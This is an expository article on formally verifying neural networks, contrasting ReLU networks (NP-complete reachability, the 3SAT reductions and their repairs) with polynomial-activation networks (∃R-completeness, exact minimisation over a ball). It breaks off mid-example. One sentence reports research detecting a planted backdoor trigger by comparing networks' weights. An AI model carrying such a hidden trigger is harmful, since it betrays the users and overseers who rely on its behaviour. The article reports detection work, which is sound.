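# Verifying neural networks with polynomial activations compared with ReLU networks

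## What is being verified, and how the two kinds of network differ

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs someone has tried. For example, Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network with two inputs and three hidden neurons that returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These results suggest that the network approximates the maximum of its inputs, but they cannot establish how large its error is on other inputs. A verifier would have to prove a limit on that error for every pair of numbers in some range.

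Most verifiers exploit the fact that the output of a ReLU network, a popular design, is a piecewise linear function of the inputs. Each output of a polynomial network is instead a single polynomial in the inputs.

### Two kinds of network

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants and f is a function called the activation. Each entry of the result is the value of one neuron, and the result is the input to the next layer. The weights and constants are set by training and stay fixed during verification. Without activations, the network would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant.

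A ReLU network uses the activation max(0, t), though some layers, usually the last, have no activation. Each neuron with this activation either passes its value on unchanged (on) or outputs zero (off). If the on-off pattern is fixed, only linear operations remain. A network with m such neurons has at most 2^m patterns, so its output is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space.

A polynomial network uses only sums, products and polynomial activations. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses one of the two common ways to build one, which keeps the layered design of a ReLU network but applies a power t^d at each neuron instead of max(0, t). The degree of the output, meaning the highest total power of the inputs, can then be as high as d^s after s layers of activations. With squares, three layers can reach degree 8 and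 ten layers can reach 1,024.

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, work with a product form that has no activation at all. From the input z the network computes x(1) = W(1)ᵀz and then repeats the step

x(n) = (W(n)ᵀz) * x(n−1) + x(n−1),

where * multiplies two lists entry by entry. After N layers a final linear map turns x(N) into the class scores. Each step multiplies by one more linear function of the original input, so the degree rises by one per step and ends at N. Every entry of x(N) is a product of N linear factors, and every score is a weighted sum of such products plus a constant.

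A polynomial network's closed form can be too large to write out. A general polynomial of degree 4 in the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image has about 16 billion coefficients. The product form avoids this problem because its number of weights grows linearly with the degree, but a verifier for images then has to work from the factors instead of the expanded polynomial.

### Why polynomial networks are in use

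Image recognition is one reason for interest in polynomial networks. Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Π-nets*, obtained good results on images, graphs and audio with deep polynomial networks that had no activation functions. Later polynomial designs trailed standard image models until Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 image categories. ConvFormer-S18, a conventional model of about the same size, reaches 83.0%. The 83.9% model is not strictly a polynomial network, because it contains a normalisation step that divides by a quantity computed from the input. A variant that uses only additions and multiplications once trained scores 82.7%, five points above the best earlier model of that kind. Wang and colleagues train networks of nearly 200 layers, and in their design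 the attainable degree doubles with each level of multiplication, so the polynomial computed by a good image model can have a very high degree.

Encrypted computation favours much lower degrees because encrypted multiplications are slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but fully homomorphic schemes support only additions and multiplications, as Li, Wu and Miao (2026) explain in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*. ReLU requires a comparison with zero, so designers replace it with a polynomial. Li and colleagues use a quadratic, αu² + βu + η, and choose its coefficients to preserve the trained network's decisions on a calibration set, without requiring a close fit to the ReLU curve. Encrypted classification ran 1.18 to 1.68 times as fast as with a standard degree-7 approximation.

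*AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) learns the coefficients during training. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the learned polynomial is 0.2339x² + 1.1185x − 0.0533. However, the activation first clips its input to a learned interval, so the trained network is only piecewise polynomial. The encrypted network also computes a different function from the ReLU network it replaces, so a proof about the ReLU network does not apply to it.

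A third use comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies bilinear layers, which have the form (Wx) * (Vx). If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one output, that output equals (w·x)(v·x), a quadratic form whose matrix can be computed from the weights without any data. The eigenvectors of this matrix show which directions in the input drive the output. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for a digit's output resemble pen strokes of that digit.

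Polynomials suit this work because composing two of them gives another polynomial, an advantage that *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use polynomial algebra to compare whole networks from their weights. They detected a planted backdoor, a hidden response to a special trigger, that comparisons on clean data missed. However, their measure averages over random inputs, while verification concerns the worst input.

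### Robustness as a minimisation problem

Verification needs a property that can be stated mathematically. Nobody can define exactly which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need a network. Other properties are easier to state, such as that a small change to an image does not change its label, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a compact network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between verifiers in which each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit.

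For robustness, the input condition describes a neighbourhood of a given input, such as an image z₀ that a classifier correctly labels as class t. The input region, the set of inputs that the claim covers, is usually a box, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, or a ball of radius ε in Euclidean distance. In many of their tests on colour images, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use boxes with ε equal to 1/255 or 2/255, one or two brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

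The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Its margin against a rival class r is

g(z) = f_t(z) − f_r(z),

the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. Robustness holds if the margin is positive over the whole input region for every rival, so the verifier has to find the minimum of g, or at least show that it lies above zero. A classifier with ten classes poses nine such problems per image. If the margin is negative anywhere in the region, that point is a counterexample: a permitted change to the image that alters its label.

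*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) formulates output-bound certification as finding the minimum and maximum of an output over the input region. A classifier's margin is the difference between two outputs, so one can fold the subtraction into the last layer and treat the margin as a single output. The margin is still piecewise linear for a ReLU network and polynomial for a polynomial network. The same methods can therefore bound a classifier's margin or the command that a neural controller sends to a motor.

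### Soundness, completeness and interval bounds

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. The competition's scoring puts far more weight on avoiding errors than on settling every case. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms, even sound ones, assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run on computers that round. When an input lies extremely close to the boundary of a property, whether it satisfies the property can depend on the software that runs the network.

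Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows at most polynomially with its size. Most verifiers therefore begin with a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer bounds the answer to the original. If the relaxed minimum of the margin is 0.2, the true minimum is at least 0.2 and the property holds. A relaxed minimum of −0.2 is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the relaxation may be too loose.

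A common relaxation for a ReLU neuron encloses its bent graph between straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between the lines and the graph the relaxation error. Branch and bound can then restore completeness by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately.

Interval bound propagation is an especially simple relaxation. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and propagates them through the network one operation at a time. The lower limit of a weighted sum is computed from the lower limits of terms with positive weights and the upper limits of terms with negative weights, and the upper limit is computed the opposite way. ReLU turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u). For a product of two quantities, the verifier multiplies their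 limits in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. These rules are sound, cover both kinds of network, and need only one pass.

Interval methods also lose information when a variable appears several times in a calculation, because they treat each appearance as an independent variable. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes this weakness, usually called the dependency problem. For example, if t is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places t − t between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

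### A two-input example

Two small networks illustrate the loss. Both take inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and begin with the same linear layer, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2. One network then squares h1 and h2, and the other applies ReLU to them.

| | Square network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 − h1² − h2² | 3 − max(0, h1) − max(0, h2) |
| True minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Interval lower bound | −3 | −1 |

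Both networks are robust over the input box, because the true minimum of the margin is 1 in each. In the square network, h1² + h2² equals 2x1² + 2x2², which is at most 4, so the margin is at least 5 − 4 = 1, and it equals 1 at the four corners of the box. In the ReLU network, if h1 and h2 are both positive, they add up to 2x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, it is at most 2 by itself. The margin is therefore at least 3 − 2 = 1, and it equals 1 all along the edge x1 = 1.

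Interval bound propagation cannot prove it for either network. It correctly bounds h1 and h2 between −2 and 2, but then lets both take their worst values at once. This gives lower bounds of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3 for the square network and 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 for the ReLU network. The method treats h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on the same two inputs. For example, h1 = 2 requires x1 = x2 = 1, which makes h2 = 0.

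The true margin ranges from 1 to 5 for the square network and from 1 to 3 for the ReLU network. In each case, the interval bound falls below the true minimum by exactly the width of the range, so the lower figure for the square network does not mean that squares are harder to bound. The example was chosen for clarity and does not prove anything about large networks.

Tests on trained polynomial networks show that the dependency problem matters in practice. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used interval bounds for the margin, they could not prove robustness for a single image, in any of the networks and at any ε in that comparison. Many of those images were in fact robust, since a tighter bound in the same study proved it for over 90% of the handwritten digits at the two smaller values of ε. For ReLU networks, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced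 a partial remedy, which carries formulas such as x + 2y through the layers for as long as possible before converting them to numbers.

A verifier thus has to use more of a network's structure than intervals retain, and that structure differs between the two kinds of network. In the example, the margin of the square network is 5 − 2x1² − 2x2² over the whole box, so it has a slope and a curvature at every point. The margin of the ReLU network is 3 − 2x1, 3 − x1 − x2, 3 − x1 + x2 or 3, depending on the signs of h1 and h2, and it has no derivative at the kinks where these pieces meet. In larger networks, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the degree of the polynomial can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Which helps a verifier more, finitely many linear cases or one smooth formula?

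## Why verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a verifier can in principle decide any property exactly by checking each piece. However, complexity theory gives good reason to think that every exact algorithm takes exponential time on some networks.

### The reachability problem

Complexity theorists study verification as a yes-or-no question called the reachability problem. An instance consists of a ReLU network with rational weights, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs. The answer is yes if some input satisfies the input inequalities and its output satisfies the output inequalities.

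Robustness over a box fits this form. Two inequalities per pixel keep the pixel within ε of its original value, and one output inequality requires the margin against a chosen rival class to be zero or less. A yes answer then means a counterexample exists. The image is robust if the answer is no for every rival class. A Euclidean ball does not fit, because describing it takes a quadratic inequality.

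A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, which is evidence of length at most polynomial in the size of the instance that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is in coNP if every no answer has such a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

Reachability is NP-complete. Proving robustness is the complement of reachability, with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is coNP-complete, as Bollig shows for a broader class of properties. People often call robustness NP-complete, which makes no difference to running time because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other. The distinction matters for proofs, because a single altered image proves that a network is not robust, but some robust networks have no short proof of robustness unless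 NP equals coNP.

### Membership in NP

Katz and colleagues put forward the NP-completeness result in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. To show membership in NP, they used the input itself as the certificate. One guesses an input, runs the network on it and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A certificate has to be short, but an input is a list of real numbers, and the 2017 proof sets no limit on how many digits those numbers need.

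Sälzer and Lange use the on-off pattern of the neurons as the certificate instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Guess one bit for each ReLU neuron, on or off.
2. Replace each equation y = max(0, s) by linear conditions. If the guess is "on", they are s ≥ 0 and y = s. If it is "off", they are s ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. Add the linear equations that connect the layers, together with the inequalities on the inputs and outputs.
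4. Solve the resulting linear program, which takes polynomial time.

Any solution of the linear program satisfies every equation of the network, so it is an input of the kind sought. Conversely, if such an input exists, its on-off pattern passes the check. The certificate is short because it has one bit per neuron.

The ReLU network in the two-input example, with h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, has only four patterns. Minimising its margin on each piece gives:

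| h1 | h2 | Margin on this piece | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 − 2x1 | 1 |
| on | off | 3 − x1 − x2 | 1 |
| off | on | 3 − x1 + x2 | 1 |
| off | off | 3 | 3 |

Four linear programs prove the network robust, although interval bounds gave only −1. With m neurons, the same method may need 2^m linear programs.

Sälzer and Lange (2022) also closed the gap in the original argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the journal version of their paper. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one of polynomial size. So whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too, and the input could have served as a certificate after all. The proof works for any activation made of finitely many linear pieces. Polynomial activations have no such pieces, and verifying networks that use them is in general complete for ∃R, a class that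 contains NP and is probably larger.

### The reduction from 3SAT

Katz and colleagues proved NP-hardness by showing that a fast verifier could also be used to solve 3SAT, a known NP-complete problem, quickly. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

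The reduction turns a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Small subnetworks, called gadgets, compute the logical operations:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- and(c1, …, cm) = c1 + … + cm

If a, b and c are all 0, the "or" gadget returns 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the expression inside the maximum is zero or negative, so the gadget returns 1. The "and" gadget adds the results for all m clauses, so its output is the number of true clauses. This number equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

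This would complete the proof if every input had to be 0 or 1. But linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow every number in between. The network itself has to reject the intermediate values, and here the 2017 proof contains a second flaw. Katz and colleagues attached to each input the gadget

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

for a small constant ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to hold only for x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that it holds for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both terms are zero and the input passes.

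With the flawed gadgets, the reduction can give the wrong answer for an unsatisfiable formula. Three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every truth assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula containing all eight is unsatisfiable. If all three inputs are 0.5, however, each literal is also 0.5, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, and every "or" gadget returns 1. The count reaches 8, so the answer to the reachability question is yes when it should be no.

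Sälzer and Lange's repair is to use

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and to require that its output be exactly 0. The two maxima add up to the distance between x and ½, so bool(x) is 0 only if that distance is ½, which means that x is 0 or 1. The following table applies the gadgets to the single clause "X1 or not X2 or X3".

| Inputs x1, x2, x3 | Literals x1, 1 − x2, x3 | "Or" output | bool outputs | Result |
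|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | accepted |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | rejected, clause false |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 | rejected, not a truth assignment |

With the repaired gadget, the answer to the reachability problem is yes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses has only 2n + m ReLU neurons and takes polynomial time to write down, so a polynomial-time verifier would solve 3SAT in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues repaired their gadget slightly differently in an extended version of their paper, but the gap in their argument for membership in NP remained. Sälzer and Lange doubted the proofs of the theorem without doubting that it was true.

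### Hardness in small and simple networks

The network in this reduction has several layers and many outputs, so one might hope that simpler networks are easier to verify. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are already enough. They combine the gadgets into a single sum,

y = Σ [max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½)] − Σ max(0, 1 − aⱼ − bⱼ − cⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the n variables, the second runs over the clauses, and aⱼ, bⱼ and cⱼ are the literals of clause j. For inputs between 0 and 1, each variable contributes at most ½, and contributes exactly ½ only if it is 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts zero if it is true and 1 if it is false. The output can therefore never exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly at a satisfying assignment. For the clause in the table, the three rows give outputs of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the limit is 1.5.

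If n/2 − y is the margin, it is positive over the whole box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding robustness is coNP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer.

Restricting the weights to a few values does not remove the NP-hardness either. The original reduction uses only the values −1, 0, ½ and 1. Sälzer and Lange go further and prove that reachability stays NP-hard if every weight and constant comes from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. If the input and output conditions may be arbitrary linear inequalities, the two values −c and c are enough for NP-hardness. They also prove that, in a network made only of ReLU neurons, the problem remains NP-hard when each neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weight.

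These proofs all depend on an input region that reaches from one truth value to the other. Robustness claims usually concern a much smaller region, so a reduction that works at any scale is more relevant to them. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives such a reduction from a graph problem called Positive Cut. The problem is to decide whether the nodes of a graph with integer edge weights, some of them negative, can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

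Their network has one input per node and computes

φ(x) = Σ w(i, j) · [max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all edges and w(i, j) is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. The bracket equals the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If the inputs are 1 for one group of nodes and 0 for the other, only edges between the groups count, and φ is the weight of the cut. Take a triangle with weights 2 between nodes 1 and 2, −1 between nodes 2 and 3, and −3 between nodes 1 and 3. Separating node 2 from the others gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the input (0, 1, 0) has a positive output. Separating node 1 gives −1, and separating node 3 gives −4.

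The reduction works without a gadget to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. Any threshold on the input values defines a cut that separates the nodes above it from those below. Averaging over thresholds shows that φ(x) is a nonnegative combination of the weights of these cuts. So if no cut has positive weight, φ is not positive anywhere.

The network has no constants, so doubling the input doubles the output. An input with a positive output still gives a positive output when it is shrunk towards zero. By adding suitable constants, Froese and colleagues move the centre of this scaling from zero to any chosen point. Verification with one hidden layer and one output is therefore coNP-hard for every input region, such as a Euclidean ball, that contains an open set, however small.

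The same network shows that approximate answers are hard to guarantee. Over a ball around zero, the maximum of φ is 0 if no cut has positive weight, and positive otherwise. An estimate guaranteed to be correct within a multiplicative factor, however large, would distinguish these two cases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time relaxation must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks.

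### Narrow networks

The reductions so far need at least one neuron per variable or node, so their layers grow with the problem. A narrow network has to hold the whole assignment in a few numbers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) encode it in the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the codes, which are necessary because a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot jump as the input passes from one digit to the next.

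Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so the difficulty that undermined the 2017 proof returns. The network cannot convert arbitrary inputs into valid codes, because any continuous function from an interval into the set of codes is constant. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, detect invalid codes instead, using the function

err(t) = ReLU(3 − t − ReLU(5 − 2t − ReLU(2 − t + ReLU(1 − t)))).

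For t between 0 and 4, err(t) is zero on the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and positive elsewhere. Setting t = 4x tests the first digit of x. For x = 29/64, t is 1.8125 and the error is 0. For x = 0.6, t is 2.4 and the error is 0.4. The network processes one digit after another and keeps the largest error so far in a separate neuron, so a single invalid digit disqualifies the input, whatever digits follow. The other three neurons in each layer carry out the computation, which in this paper is simulating an arbitrary Turing machine.

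Verification is therefore NP-complete even for networks with only four neurons per layer. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove hardness at the same width by a direct reduction from 3SAT. At width 1, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because the network computes a monotone function of one variable with polynomially many pieces. At width 3, the problem is NP-complete if the input must be a valid code. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, its complexity at widths 2 and 3 is still open.

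These constructions use depth in place of width. If one applies the same width-4 block repeatedly, as when a neural controller runs in a feedback loop, it is undecidable whether the state ever enters a given set. Bournez and colleagues also show that verification is NP-complete for smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, with six neurons per layer and a fixed tolerance on the output, but the theorem requires a non-polynomial activation.

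### Restrictions that restore tractability

A network without ReLU neurons is linear, so a single linear program is enough to verify it. Sälzer and Lange's membership proof extends this to networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons. If there are at most k of them, a verifier can check all 2^k patterns, which takes polynomial time for fixed k.

Their result counts every ReLU neuron in the network, but the argument also works if we count only the neurons whose input could be either positive or negative. If interval bounds show that the value entering a neuron is positive over the whole input region, the neuron is always on, and the verifier can replace it with a linear equation. If the value is always negative, the verifier can replace the output with zero. The verifier has to guess only the states of the remaining, undecided neurons. With 10 undecided neurons there are 1,024 linear programs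 to solve, and with 30 there are about a billion, regardless of how many other neurons the network has. Bournez and colleagues describe the number of undecided neurons as the quantity that governs complete solvers in practice, and they list the parameterized complexity of verification in this number as an open problem.

A small number of inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. Consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. Froese and colleagues (2025) give a limit on the number of its linear regions that grows like n^((ℓ−1)d). If d and ℓ are both fixed, this is a polynomial in n, and a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program on each. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons and two inputs, the limit is on the order of 10,000 regions. Each further input multiplies the limit by 100, so the method is useless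 for images.

The problem remains NP-hard if only the number of inputs is fixed, even to one, because the depth can grow. It also remains NP-hard if only the depth is fixed, because the number of inputs can grow, as the reductions with one hidden layer show.

The exponential time hypothesis is the widely used assumption that solving 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. For networks of constant depth, the number of inputs, d, has to appear in the exponent of n. This rules out, for example, a running time of 2^d times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network, which would have been practical for controllers with few inputs and very large layers.

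### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness describes the hardest instances of each size. Unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound and complete and run in polynomial time on every ReLU network. The reductions also show that limiting depth, width or the range of weights is not enough to change this. Sälzer and Lange conclude that polynomial-time verification is unlikely to be possible for any practically relevant class of networks.

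That conclusion is stronger than the proofs support for trained networks. The proofs use hand-built instances to show that a class such as "one hidden layer, one output" contains hard cases. Whether training ever produces similar ones is an empirical question. Bournez and colleagues say that their results fit the observation that depth is the main factor in how much computation complete verifiers need, but that worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

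Their own construction is unusual because it amplifies small differences. Each step that moves to the next digit multiplies a value by 4, so after k steps a difference in the input has grown by a factor of about 4^k. They suspect that a repeatedly applied block would be easier to analyse if it could not enlarge differences. For wide networks, however, verification remains hard even when the slopes are small. Dividing all the output weights of the Positive Cut network by a million makes it almost flat but leaves the sign of every output unchanged, and the verifier only has to determine the sign.

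Verification can be hard on every small region in theory and still be easy on small regions in practice because all neurons in the Positive Cut construction switch between on and off exactly at the centre of the input region. However small the region is, every neuron with a nonzero weight vector stays undecided. In a trained network, even one neuron is unlikely to switch exactly at a given test image. If none does, interval bounds fix the sign of every neuron for a sufficiently small ε, and one linear program completes the proof. As ε grows, more neurons become undecided, and the number of possible on/off patterns can double with each one. The difficulty of a robustness query in practice therefore depends on how many neurons are undecided at the chosen ε and how many of their patterns a verifier can rule out without checking them individually.

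## Why polynomial activations are harder in general and easier in one case

The proof that ReLU verification is in NP relies on guessing the neurons' on-off states. A network with squaring activations has no such states, so its verification may not be in NP. Wurm (2023) worked out how the difficulty of the reachability problem depends on the activation in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*.

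| Activation | Exact reachability |
|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial time |
| Piecewise linear with rational coefficients, but not linear (for example ReLU) | NP-complete |
| Any polynomial of degree 2 or more | ∃R-complete |
| Exponential function | ∃R-hard |
| Sigmoid, tanh | NP-hard, possibly undecidable |

The last row also draws on *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, 2023), which shows that verification with sigmoid or tanh is decidable if and only if a long-open problem of Tarski's has a positive answer. In this classification, polynomial networks are thus harder to verify than ReLU networks, but an algorithm for verifying them exists.

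### The class ∃R

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class ∃R contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time, and the hardest of these are ∃R-complete. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys ∃R-complete problems, including the art gallery problem of finding the fewest guards that can watch every point of a polygon.

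∃R contains NP, because the equation x² = x forces a variable to be 0 or 1, and a polynomial system can then express any logical formula. Canny proved in 1988 that ∃R lies in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These were the best general bounds for decades. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, tightens the upper bound with a proof that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely. The proof places ∃R in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, a part of PSPACE built from machines that can determine whether most of their possible computations accept. OpenAI published a similar proof a week later, with a bound at level 26.

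Calling polynomial activations harder assumes that ∃R and NP are different classes, which most researchers consider likely but nobody has proved. As with ReLU, robustness is the complement of reachability, so its matching class is ∀R, the complement of ∃R.

### From squares to any polynomial system

The two-input example already contains the main step of the hardness proof. With h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2,

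x1·x2 = (h1² − h2²)/4,

so two square neurons compute a product. Two more can pass a value through a layer unchanged, because t = ((t + 1)² − (t − 1)²)/4. Other polynomial activations can imitate squares. For cubes, t² = ((t + 1)³ − (t − 1)³ − 2)/6, and for higher degrees one can take differences repeatedly until a quadratic remains.

We can encode a polynomial system by breaking it into steps of the form u + v = w and u·v = w, and giving the network one input for each quantity. The sums are linear, so they can go into the conditions on the inputs. For each product, one output computes u·v − w, and the output condition requires it to be 0. The answer to the reachability problem is then yes exactly when the system has a solution, and the network needs only one hidden layer. Conversely, reachability for any polynomial network is in ∃R, because we can give each neuron a variable and an equation.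 The resulting system stays short even if the expanded polynomial would be enormous.

A robustness query has a single margin instead of a list of output conditions, so a second layer squares the error in every elementary step, and the margin is the sum of these squares. The margin is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a solution, so the network is robust if and only if the system has no solution. The input region can be a box, because *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) shows that the problem stays ∃R-complete when every variable is restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. A small ε does not help in the worst case, because larger weights in the first layer can scale a small box up to any size required.

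### What a certificate would need

Three things that make the ReLU certificate work are missing here.

If a ReLU network with rational weights has a counterexample in a box, it has a rational one. With square activations, the only solution can be irrational. For example, we can use the network above with output (h1² − h2²)/4 and require that x1 = 2·x2, that both inputs lie between 0 and 2, and that the output equals 1. Substituting gives x1² = 2, so the only solution is x1 = √2 and x2 = 1/√2. A search through rational inputs could get arbitrarily close to this solution but never reach it.

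Rational numbers can also be too long to write down. Starting from 2 and squaring n times gives 2^(2^n), so ten layers of squares produce a number with 1,025 bits, and thirty produce one with about a billion. Each ReLU layer, by contrast, adds only a limited number of digits to its input. Checking even a single given image in exact arithmetic can therefore be hard for a deep polynomial network. The underlying problem, called PosSLP, is to decide whether a program that starts from 1 and repeatedly adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier results ends with a positive number. A deep network of squares can carry out any such program, and nobody has shown that PosSLP is in NP. According to Schaefer and colleagues, Cardinal conjectures that an NP machine with instant answers to PosSLP questions could solve exactly the problems in ∃R.

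Third, the problem no longer splits into a finite list of linear cases. Guessing one bit per neuron doesn't make y = s² linear, because the parabola curves everywhere.

### One hidden layer of squares over a ball

The hardness proof for robustness used two layers of squares. With one hidden layer, each score is a quadratic polynomial, and so is the margin. If the input region is a Euclidean ball, a verifier can find the margin's minimum in polynomial time, even if it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

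Let z₀ be the centre of the ball, r its radius and x = z − z₀ the change to the input. The margin has the form

g = c + 2bᵀx + xᵀQx, with Q = Σ aⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j and aⱼ is the weight of its output in the margin. Q is a symmetric matrix, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other. In coordinates y₁, …, yₙ along these eigenvectors, the mixed terms disappear:

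g = c + Σ (λᵢyᵢ² + 2βᵢyᵢ).

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Q and βᵢ are the coordinates of b. The ball remains a ball. If λᵢ is negative, the margin curves downwards in direction i.

Now choose a number μ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, and add μ(‖y‖² − r²) to the margin. Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so the new function is never greater than g. It also raises every eigenvalue by μ. If μ is larger than −λᵢ for every i, the new function is convex, and setting its derivatives to zero gives its minimum at

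yᵢ = −βᵢ/(λᵢ + μ).

Suppose this point lies exactly on the surface of the ball. The added term is then zero, so g and the new function agree there. No other point of the ball can have a smaller margin, because g is at least as large as the new function, which has its minimum here. It remains to find a μ for which the point lies on the surface:

Σ βᵢ²/(λᵢ + μ)² = r².

This is one equation in one unknown, however many pixels the image has. As μ grows from −λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, the left side normally falls from infinity to zero, so there is exactly one solution. Each step of bisection gives one more binary digit of that solution. Polynomially many digits are enough to determine the sign of the minimum, because the minimum is a root of a polynomial of moderate size.

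There are two special cases. If the solution μ is negative, the margin is convex and its lowest point lies inside the ball, so μ = 0 gives the answer. If b has no component along the eigenvectors for λ_min, the left side may stay below r² for every permitted μ. When λ_min is zero or negative, one then sets μ = −λ_min and moves the point along one of these eigenvectors until it reaches the surface. This movement does not change the value of the new function.

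Consider a small example with the margin

g = 1.4 + (x1 + 1.8)² − (x2 − 0.8)²

over the ball of radius 1 around zero. The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and b is (1.8, 0.8). The equation for the multiplier is

3.24/(1 + μ)² + 0.64/(μ − 1)² = 1.

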